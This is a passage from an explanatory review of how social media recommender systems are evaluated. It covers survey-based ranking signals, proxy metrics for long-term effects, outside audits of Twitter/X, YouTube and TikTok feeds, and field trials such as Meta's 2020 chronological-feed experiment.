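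In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent. Meta had trained the model on the same question, so ratings should improve if the model worked. The improvement does show that the model's predictions hold up in live use, which the offline scores could not show. Total engagement also rose by 5.2 per cent, so ranking by stated interest apparently did not reduce engagement. That gain is unusually large for a mature system (a typical improvement at Kuaishou adds about 0.1 per cent to watch time), and Meta's announcement does not define "total engagement" or give margins of error.

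Engagement probably still has the most influence on ranking. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public explanation updated in June 2026, lists ten of the system's significant predictions, including how long someone will watch a reel and whether they will like or hide it. None of the ten is a predicted survey answer, although the list is incomplete.

### Training on very few answers

Kuaishou asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views and that viewers click on it less than 2 per cent of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. A ranker trained on these answers and ordinary behaviour together would learn mostly from the behaviour.

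To prevent this, the engineers added a small module to the network that learns to predict satisfaction from the survey answers. Training the module doesn't alter the main model, which can use the module's output. The engineers then used a separate training signal, based on pairs of videos with different survey answers, to teach the main model to rank the more satisfying video higher. They adapted this last step from a method for training language models on human preferences.

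In a seven-day test of the system in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.93 and 0.53 per cent, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65 and 1.13 per cent, and watch time rose by about half a per cent in both.

Kuaishou asks people to rate a video only if they have watched at least seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This ensures that they have seen enough to judge, but a video that most people abandon after two seconds gets hardly any ratings, so the ranker has to rely on users' behaviour instead.

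Li and colleagues also found that people who said they were satisfied had engaged with the video more than usual, and took this as a sign that the answers were reliable. But a survey whose answers always matched behaviour would add no information. The most informative answers are those that conflict with behaviour, such as when someone watched to the end but was dissatisfied.

Predicted survey answers also match real ones only loosely. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between them was typically about 0.2. If both follow bell curves, a video with a predicted rating two standard deviations above average will, on average, get a real rating only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Such predictions are of little use for any single view, but they can still improve the average rating over thousands of views. Several platforms found that the same model worked better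 for some topics and users than for others.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. Participants had seen very different results from asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, few people choose anything below 4, which may be why YouTube once offered a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Some platforms reword survey questions until the answers agree with quality measures they already use. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. A question chosen this way can help a company defend demoting a post, but the answers are not independent evidence that users want it demoted.

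Even so, signals other than engagement have produced some good results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 Facebook test that ranked political posts partly by whether people would find them worth their time. Views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent in 15 days. In 2022 Facebook used small negative signals, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to predict what people would dislike. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 per cent, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. The rise in ratings is good evidence because the model was trained on clicks on the X, not on those ratings. *USM* (2024) describes using surveys in the feed for a similar purpose, because rankers have few negative signals to learn from and tend to underuse them.

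### Asking people whether they will return

In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research, a second group at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared this question with the interest question from Reels and with "Was this video worth your time?" Between December 2024 and January 2025 they collected about 199,000 answers in 18 countries. Unlike Kuaishou, they also asked about videos that people had skipped.

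They first interviewed eight people to check that they understood the question. Then they compared the three questions by averaging each user's answers for each type of content. The new question's correlation was 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest, so the three seem to measure related but different things. Finally, they tested whether an answer helped to predict if the person would watch videos on the platform again the next day:

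| Information used | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 0.830 |
| With the answer on returning | 83.0% | 0.860 |
| With the answer on time well spent | 78.0% | 0.828 |
| With the answer on interest | 78.2% | 0.838 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Answers to the question Meta uses for Reels barely predicted who would return the next day.

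A gain of five percentage points is surprisingly large for one answer about one video, since people may watch dozens in a sitting and a single one should rarely decide whether they return. The answer probably also reflects how people feel about the platform in general, because someone who opens it every day can truthfully answer "very likely" after almost any video. The answer would then predict well who returns without showing that the video influenced them.

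An A/B test can show whether ranking by the answers makes people return. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict a positive answer, leaving out neutral ones. The ranker boosted videos with a predicted probability above 0.76, demoted those below 0.38 and left the rest alone. These are some of the changes after 14 days:

| | Change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
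| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

Sessions rose by about one extra visit per 3,300, and the true increase could be close to zero. The fall in reported content was about 45 times as large and much more certain. The test is therefore much better evidence that the new ranking removed unwelcome videos than that it brought people back, even though the question was whether people would return. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day test cannot establish whether users benefit in the longer run.

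### Waiting for the long-term effect

A classic example of a misleading short-term metric comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts, which were now useful by comparison with the results. Bing's top executives had set goals for its share of all queries and for revenue per search, so the bug would have looked like a large success on those goals alone.

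To find a better metric, the researchers split the total number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for 20,000 queries in total. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 increases the total to 22,000. If disappointed users then cut back to 9 sessions a month, the total falls to 19,800, which is lower than before the bug. Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judged experiments because they reasoned that satisfied users come back more often. The choice rested on that reasoning, since they don't report what happened to sessions during the faulty experiment.

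Google faced a similar problem with adverts. Suppose a user sees 100 adverts a month and clicks on 2 per cent of them. If Google shows 120, clicks rise from 2 to 2.4. But if the extra adverts are poor, the user may learn to ignore adverts in general, a habit called ad blindness. If the click rate then drops to 1.6 per cent, the 120 adverts get only 1.92 clicks.

A long A/B test isn't enough to measure how users learn to respond to adverts, because the number of adverts on a page also has an immediate effect on clicks. That effect varies with the season and with other changes to the site, often by more than the effect of learning. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions, one of which is to show both groups the same adverts once the test ends. Any remaining difference in how they click must come from what they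 experienced during the test.

This method gives no answer until the test ends, which can take months. The other method adds a group that sees the changed page for only one day and is redrawn each day from people who normally see the ordinary page. That day, this group and the long-term group see the same kind of page, so any difference in clicking comes from their past experience. This let the researchers track the learning as it happened. In ten tests of different changes, people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then settled at a new level.

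Google later cut the number of adverts in its mobile search results by about half over two years, and says this benefited both users and the business. The researchers identified people by cookies, which many people delete, so the long-term groups may not have been typical. They doubt that this explains the results, because the quality of the adverts predicted how people's clicking changed. They also point out that randomising users can't reveal how advertisers respond. Similarly, randomising users on a video site can't reveal how creators respond.

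Later experiments at other companies found effects that reversed over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a group of Facebook users for whom the company switched off many penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts, and on that result, removing the penalties for everyone would have looked like an improvement. After two years, they were less active than other users.

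At YouTube, demoting tabloid-style videos lowered watch time by 0.5 per cent after three weeks. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group of users who did not get the change. Goodrow later wrote in a blog post that 0.5 per cent was the size of the eventual rise, so the accounts are inconsistent on this figure. The reported comparison with a holdout group makes it less likely that the rise was just YouTube's ordinary growth.

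In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used a holdout group at Facebook to study the effects of adverts over nine years. But few product teams can wait even three months for each decision, so platforms look for short-term metrics that predict the long-term result.

### Choosing a short-term metric by its record

A platform that has run many experiments can check which short-term metrics have predicted the long-term effect. Here are five past tests with invented results:

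| Test | Clicks in the first two weeks | High ratings in the first two weeks | Visits six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4% | −2% | −0.1% |
| 2 | +2% | +3% | +0.2% |
| 3 | 0% | +1% | 0% |
| 4 | −2% | 0% | +0.1% |
| 5 | −4% | −2% | −0.2% |

Across the five tests, the change in clicks has a correlation of 0.30 with the change in later visits, and the change in ratings has a correlation of 0.89. Ratings seem to be a much better guide. But few people answer surveys, so ratings in a new test will contain more random noise than clicks. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two considerations in one formula:

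quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between a change's true effects on the metric and on the long-term outcome. "Signal" is the variance of the true effects on the metric across experiments. "Noise" is the variance of the random error in a single test, and it is inversely proportional to the number of users.

The best metric depends on the size of the test. Suppose the correlations in the table are the true ones, and that in a small test the noise is 0.15 times the signal for clicks and 15 times the signal for ratings. Clicks then have a quality of 0.28 and ratings 0.22, so clicks are the better metric. With 15 times as many users, clicks improve to 0.30 and ratings to 0.63, so ratings are better.

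The researchers, all at Google or Google DeepMind, applied this to 307 past A/B tests of a large recommender. One candidate metric was statistically significant in 37 per cent of tests but often didn't match the long-term outcome. Another matched it far more often but was significant in only 6 per cent. A mix of metrics whose weights depended on the size of each test had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. Even 0.30 is low, because if effects are normally distributed around zero, the mix would point in the same direction as the true long-term effect in only about 60 per cent of tests, although it would do better in tests with large, clear effects.

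Sometimes a company can observe the outcome it cares about during the test, but only roughly. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studied this problem at Netflix, where one team cares about plays but can measure clicks more precisely. Across 50 variants in 15 tests, about 60 per cent had a significant effect on clicks and 25 per cent on plays. Chou calculated how much weight each should get when the team decides whether to launch a change:

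| Users per group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | About 10% | About 90% |

Chou estimates that the blend gives better decisions than either metric alone, but the estimates come from a model fitted to past tests rather than a live comparison of the decision rules. Plays are also a fairly short-term outcome, and people can regret what they play, though Chou treats plays as closer to long-term engagement than clicks are.

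Chou's simulations also show a danger in relying on a proxy alone. If a change truly raises clicks but has no effect on plays, a small test will often miss the rise in clicks, but a very large test will almost certainly find it, and the company will launch a useless change. Larger tests normally reduce mistakes, but they make this one more likely unless the proxy and the outcome are perfectly aligned.

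Noise that two metrics share can also mislead. If the group that gets a change happens to include more heavy users, its clicks and visits will both be higher, even if the change did nothing. Over many tests, these chance differences make clicks look like a better predictor of visits than they are. In a simulated example by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but the raw results would show about 0.53. They used a statistical model to separate the real effects from the noise. Chou instead split the users in each test in half and compared clicks in one half with plays in the other. This made little difference to the Netflix results.

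Both methods also assume that future experiments will resemble past ones, and Tripuraneni and colleagues warn that their method may fail when conditions change a lot. Choosing a metric can itself change the conditions. Survey ratings may have a good record in past experiments because they rose only when recommendations improved. Once a team's success depends on those ratings, someone may find that simplifying the survey or moving it to another part of the screen also raises them, without making the videos better.

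### Whether surveys and retention are proxies too

These methods arguably only replace one proxy with another. Retention is certainly a proxy. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content, people who overestimate the value of a visit may keep returning to something that makes them worse off.

The question about returning has the same problem. Someone who wants to stop watching but can't could truthfully answer "very likely", and the ranker would boost the video. Asking people about their intentions helps a platform predict their behaviour better, but they may not approve of that behaviour.

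Choosing survey questions only by how well they predict retention would therefore be a mistake. "Worth your time" did not help predict who returned the next day, so a company interested only in retention might drop it. But if people often return to things they regret, a good measure of regret would not help predict who returns either. Ratings given straight after a video have a different weakness, because they can't record regret that sets in at the end of the evening.

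The measurements are still useful despite these faults, because different proxies fail in different ways. A misleading headline raises clicks but should lower ratings, so a change that improves both is less likely to be exploiting a flaw in either measure. Random surveys are also harder to manipulate than likes, because creators can ask fans to press a button but can't choose who gets surveyed. Creators can still learn which kinds of video earn high ratings, however. A platform could add a further check by keeping one survey question out of training. For example, Meta could train on answers about interest and judge the result by whether people found the videos worth their time.

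Companies have also surveyed users about their general well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to assess its "meaningful social interactions" ranking. According to Cunningham and colleagues, those who had the new ranking reported the same well-being as a group that had kept the old one for six months. In another test that year, the change raised the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. These results complicate the internal record from the same year, in which many users said that their feeds had got worse.

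However, the well-being result cannot rule out small harms. If the two groups were of equal size, a survey of 100,000 people can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.02 standard deviations. The survey could also miss a serious effect on a small group. A feed full of diet videos may be harmless to most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder, and the average over all users would barely change.

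Workshop participants had more success with narrow questions. Meta has regularly asked users whether they had experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and other specific problems in the past seven days. In a 2020 experiment using questions like these, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying that people reported less severe but no less common.

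## Outside audits of what feeds amplify

Facebook can survey 100,000 of its users and withhold a ranking change from some of them. Outsiders can do neither, but they can use a browser extension to record what a volunteer's feed displays and ask the volunteer about it. They also need something to compare the feed with, because a feed may be full of angry posts either because the ranking promoted them or because the user follows angry people.

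### Two timelines for one user

To separate these explanations, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected two timelines for each user at the same moment. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a Chrome extension. It recorded the first ten tweets in Twitter's ranked timeline and covered the page so that the user could not see them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. This chronological timeline depends on whom a person follows but not on any prediction of engagement.

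Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two timelines shuffled together. They rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side, and said how the tweet changed their view of each side. These are some of the differences between the ranked and chronological timelines, in standard deviations:

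| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings follow bell curves, a difference of 0.47 means that a random tweet from the ranked timeline is angrier than a random one from the chronological timeline about 63 per cent of the time. Of the political tweets in the ranked timeline, 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38 per cent of those in the chronological timeline. The ranked tweets also left readers with a worse opinion of the other side (by 0.17) and a slightly better one of their own (by 0.08).

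Readers of the ranked timeline felt a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether a ranking brings users back.

In one audit, people liked Twitter's ranked selection only slightly more than the chronological one overall, and they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site. This mismatch between time spent and stated preference on political tweets suggests that the ranking had the wrong target, though the study's data aren't enough to determine which predicted action was responsible.

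Comparing a ranked timeline with a chronological one probably understates the ranking's total effect. Over the years, the ranking influences whom people follow and what authors write, and both changes make the chronological timeline more like the ranked one.

### Ranking by what people ask for

The researchers also tested a different ranking. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user wanted less. Then they kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new timeline had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

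However, almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Twitter's ranking had, if anything, shown people more of their opponents, who wrote 16 per cent of the political tweets it selected, compared with 11 per cent of those in the chronological timeline. The new ranking gave people what they asked for, which included hearing less from opponents. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the ranking is meant to satisfy users or to keep the public well informed.

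Milli and colleagues made a small change, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. Hostility fell sharply, without the side effect of people seeing more from their own side. There must have been many ties, because about twenty tweets had only three possible scores.

This trial had a very small pool of tweets, and engagement ranking had already picked half of them, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The trial also used people's actual answers. A live system would have to predict those answers, and it would probably achieve less because predictions match real answers only loosely.

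### Which accounts gain

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same data to study who benefited. They call the method "counterfactual feeds" because the chronological timeline approximates what the same user would have seen at that moment without the ranking. About three-quarters of the participants leaned left, so the researchers matched 188 of them with the 188 who leaned right.

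Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one, and left-leaning accounts reached fewer. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological timelines and 179 of the ranked ones. The satirical site The Onion reached 43 fewer people in the ranked timeline, the Associated Press 40 fewer and the New York Times 33 fewer.

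The political lean largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for how accounts behaved and whether Musk had interacted with them. Leaning right then made no detectable difference, though left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones. Accounts gained viewers if they posted more "agitating" tweets, meaning ones that stir up conflict, or if Musk had replied to or reposted them. They lost viewers if they posted more about politics or included more links to other sites.

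This suggests that the ranking rewarded conflict more than party affiliation. The evidence is correlational, though, and Musk may have replied to certain accounts because the ranking had already shown them to him. A language model assigned the "agitating" labels, which agreed reasonably but imperfectly with one person's reading of 200 tweets. Together, the factors explained about a quarter of the variation in who gained.

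### Users' values and X's ranking

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's feed with users' basic values, which are more stable than their ratings of single tweets, since those may depend on mood. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X about 19 values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and security. A browser extension collected each user's For You feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. A language model labelled the values in each post, and the researchers calculated which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the For You feed.

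They then compared the order in which a person ranked the values with the order in which X amplified them. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The table shows the study's results for Schwartz's four broad groups of values, next to the rankings of two invented users:

| Group of values | Amplification by X | Order on X | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation (security, tradition) | +0.133 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
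| Openness to change | +0.034 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.036 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-transcendence (caring, concern for others) | −0.054 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The correlation with X's order is −0.4 for User A, who puts caring first, and +0.4 for User B, who puts security and tradition first.

With all 19 values, the average correlation was −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. A replication gave −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans, so the misalignment is well supported for Democrats but not for Republicans. People's values did match the posts available from accounts they followed, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties.

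Users A and B get opposite results from the same feed. The study's amplification figures also appear to come from one model of all the participants' feeds, not a separate one for each person. The gap between the parties could therefore arise because Democrats and Republicans hold different values, without X learning what annoys each Democrat. A negative correlation also doesn't mean that a feed mostly contains posts its user objects to. If most of the available posts suit a user, a ranking can favour the ones that don't and still leave them in the minority.

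### When a reply means the opposite

To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did over the next 24 hours. People in both parties mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. The researchers propose a feedback loop:

1. A user sees a post that offends them and replies to object.
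2. X counts the reply as engagement, just as it would count a friendly one.
3. The model learns to expect more replies from this user to similar posts.
4. The value formula gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, so similar posts move up the feed and the user finds more to object to.

Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking an agreeable post and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it. For an offensive post, the chances are 0.5 per cent and 2 per cent. If a like is worth 1 and a reply 27, the agreeable post scores 0.127 and the offensive one 0.545. If a reply is worth ten likes, as in the weights X published in August 2026, the scores are 0.11 and 0.205, and the offensive post still ranks higher.

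How well a reply indicates the user's interest depends on the post. A reply to a friend's holiday photo usually means the person was glad to see it, while a reply to a political opponent's taunt often means the reverse. A ranking formula with a single positive weight for replies counts both the same way. That weight works well enough while most replies are between friends, but it fails when the ranking uses it to choose provocative posts by strangers. To correct this proxy misgeneralization, the formula would have to weight replies by context.

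X seems to have tried this. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a post by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction). According to Bier, X multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts in July 2026, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Bier could see the system, so his account is valuable support for the explanation. But he did not say how X measured ragebait or whether users liked their feeds more afterwards.

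The study's evidence for the loop is weak. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement. If that share refers to the same records, the finding rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the loop needs a causal test. They also found that posts popular across X tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, which could tilt a Democrat's feed toward those values even if that person never replied to anyone.

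Likes and reposts made up more than nine-tenths of engagement, and they mostly went to posts that matched people's values. Some coverage went further than the data. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, the university institute that helped fund the work, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

### Whether people mean what they say

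Economists often trust what people do, which they call revealed preference, over what people say. A person may claim to want careful reporting because it sounds better than wanting gossip. Similarly, if people exaggerate how much they value caring, and X's ranking disfavours posts about caring, the measured misalignment will be greater than the actual misalignment.

The wish to look good probably doesn't fully explain people's answers, however. Their stated values also matched the accounts they had chosen to follow, and they hadn't chosen those accounts to impress a researcher. In the Twitter study, participants who only wanted to look good would presumably have rejected all hostile tweets, but ranking tweets by participants' actual ratings left attacks on the other side about as common as before.

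*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examined this gap in 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but had not engaged with those sources any more than with low-quality ones.

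The interviews can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded four people who did not have one. The interviews are more useful for learning how people explain the gap. One participant liked a single conspiracy post and then got many more.

In the interviews, participants built a feed for an imaginary user from 15 posts. Their feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than random selections did, and relied more on trustworthy sources. They also included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers. This seems to contradict the Twitter result, but the Twitter users were rating tweets for themselves, and it is easier to choose a balanced feed for somebody else. The 15 posts also came from a deliberately balanced set.

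Both kinds of preference may capture something real. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first set and enjoyed it more, but the second set left them feeling better off and more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive users predicts a similar split between what people choose and what benefits them.

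### Accounts run by software

Recruiting volunteers is expensive, and researchers cannot give the same person two different histories on a platform. Many audits therefore use automated accounts, often called sock puppets, which watch or like posts according to a plan and record what the platform recommends.

For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts on YouTube. Each account watched 100 videos of a single political leaning, anywhere from very left to very right, and then followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. Accounts trained on very right-wing videos got another as their first homepage recommendation 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the very left. But following the recommendations hardly made the videos more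 extreme. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the average for congenial videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on the far right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the far left.

The same audit found that at most 2.5 per cent of recommendations came from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic, yet about a third of the accounts encountered at least one. Headlines based on these two figures would give opposite impressions, but the figures are compatible because small rates add up over many recommendations. With a 2.5 per cent chance at each of 20 steps, about 40 per cent of users would see such a channel.

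These accounts can't reveal what a real person would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this with viewing records from a large panel of Americans. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos that a real person had watched. One then continued with that person's next 60 videos, while the others let YouTube choose, by taking the top sidebar suggestion, a random sidebar suggestion or a random homepage suggestion. The researchers calculated

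effect of the user's own choices = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

Across the 125 viewing histories tested, people on average watched more partisan videos than YouTube would have chosen for them, and the gap was widest for those who watched the most far-right content. After an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

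This is good evidence that YouTube did not pull passive viewers towards extremes in early 2023. It is weaker evidence about people who choose among the suggestions. A partisan who always picks the most partisan of 30 videos may reach more extreme videos than an account that picks at random. The real users had also seen YouTube's recommendations for years, so the formula may count earlier effects of the recommender as their own choice. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube began demoting borderline videos.

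Audits also disagree about which political side a platform favours. In the study by Haroon and colleagues, the first homepage recommendation for centrist accounts was a right-wing or very right-wing video 44 per cent of the time. Another audit, which used 360 accounts, is titled *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. The answer evidently depends on how researchers classify videos and what their accounts watch.

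An audit may find a consistent lean without identifying its cause. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 323 runs with new TikTok accounts during the presidential campaign. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 per cent more content that favoured their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2 per cent, while Republican accounts received anti-Republican ones at 5.8 per cent. The lean was larger than the researchers' 48 models predicted from likes, comments, plays and follower counts. But public counts omit how long people watched, and only 23 per cent of the videos had transcripts that the researchers could classify. They conclude that their data cannot determine the cause.

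Critics often say that sock puppets behave too simply. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model run 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. Each account had one of 14 invented personalities, and the model controlled how the account reacted to each post. The For You feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological Following feed. Changing only an account's apparent age, sex or location made little difference on average, but the effects went in different directions for different personalities.

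The accounts could like a post, open its replies, follow its author or ignore it, but they could not reply, so angry replies of their own cannot explain why they saw more toxic posts. The ranking may have learned from other people's replies or from something else. Replies may still matter, but a user's feed can become more hostile without the user arguing with anyone.

Automated accounts can also put behaviour and stated preference in direct conflict. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, copied TikTok accounts by sending one account's viewing record to TikTok's servers on behalf of another. They then had the copies of an account that had watched cooking videos behave in different ways:

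| Treatment of cooking videos | Cooking videos among the next 200 |
|---|---|
| Watched | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 16% |
| Watched, then marked "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last row shows that an explicit request can outweigh a completed view, at least when the user repeats the request for every video. Few users may benefit, because TikTok puts the button in the Share menu or behind a long press. When accounts later began watching cooking videos again, the topic came back in all five runs that had used skipping and in two of the five that had used the button. Its return is hard to call a fault, because people who start watching cooking videos again may have changed their minds.

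### From amplification to harm

The people in these audits are not typical users. Everyone in the Twitter study was a paid online worker willing to install a browser extension, and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 43 per cent of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The X study set quotas for party, gender and ethnicity, so its sample is more balanced in those respects. But its participants also had to let researchers record their feeds. Neither extension could record what people saw in the phone app.

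Platforms also change faster than journals publish studies of them. The X data date from autumn 2024, and the results appeared in August 2026. In between, X rebuilt its recommender and, by Bier's account, changed how it used predicted replies. Readers can learn from the study how a fault arose, but not whether today's feed still has it.

Even a perfect measurement of amplification would not show whether it harmed anyone. Milli and colleagues recorded how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, and those feelings may not last. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable short-term effect on their attitudes. The researchers could not rule out effects from longer exposure or on a small group of vulnerable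 people.

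## Field trials of changed rankings and user controls

To find out how a ranking affects people over weeks or months, researchers have to change people's real feeds and pick at random who gets the change. Some have done this with a platform's help. Others have paid people to switch a setting or asked them to install a browser extension that rearranges posts before they appear.

### Switching the ranking off

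The largest of these trials took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, run with Meta, in which some users got a chronological feed while others kept the ranked one. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023) puts the sample at 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings.

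People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active on them. Over about three months, their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not detectably change. Two related trials on Facebook, one that removed reshared posts and one that showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on polarisation.

The fall in time spent is good evidence that Meta's ranking raised engagement, its proxy objective. The political result is harder to interpret because a chronological feed discards everything useful the ranking had learned, along with the engagement target. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that such a feed mixes in posts from every group a person has joined and doesn't penalize people who post constantly. The trial therefore compared ranking with no ranking and didn't test a ranking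 with a better target.

Meta also changed the ranked feed while the trial was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point to 63 emergency "break-glass" measures that Meta introduced around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, without reporting these measures. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent after election day.

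The drop began on 3 November, so it overlapped with the last 51 of the trial's 91 days. If the emergency changes caused the whole drop and affected only the ranked feed, that feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content without them, but the gap would have been about 32 per cent instead of 41. This estimate is rough, partly because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, one by the outlet and the other by how often users had reported the account.

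Science, which had published the trial, added an editorial about the concerns. Its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, said that no correction was warranted but that readers of the paper should know of the criticism, according to a press report copied in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions. The criticism also applies to the political result, because the comparison group had an unusually cautious ranking for more than half of the trial. The null result is therefore weak evidence about the ranking Facebook normally uses.

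### Switching the ranking on

The Facebook trial was also limited because everyone in it had already used a ranked feed for years. If ranking had changed their opinions, it could have done so long before the trial began.

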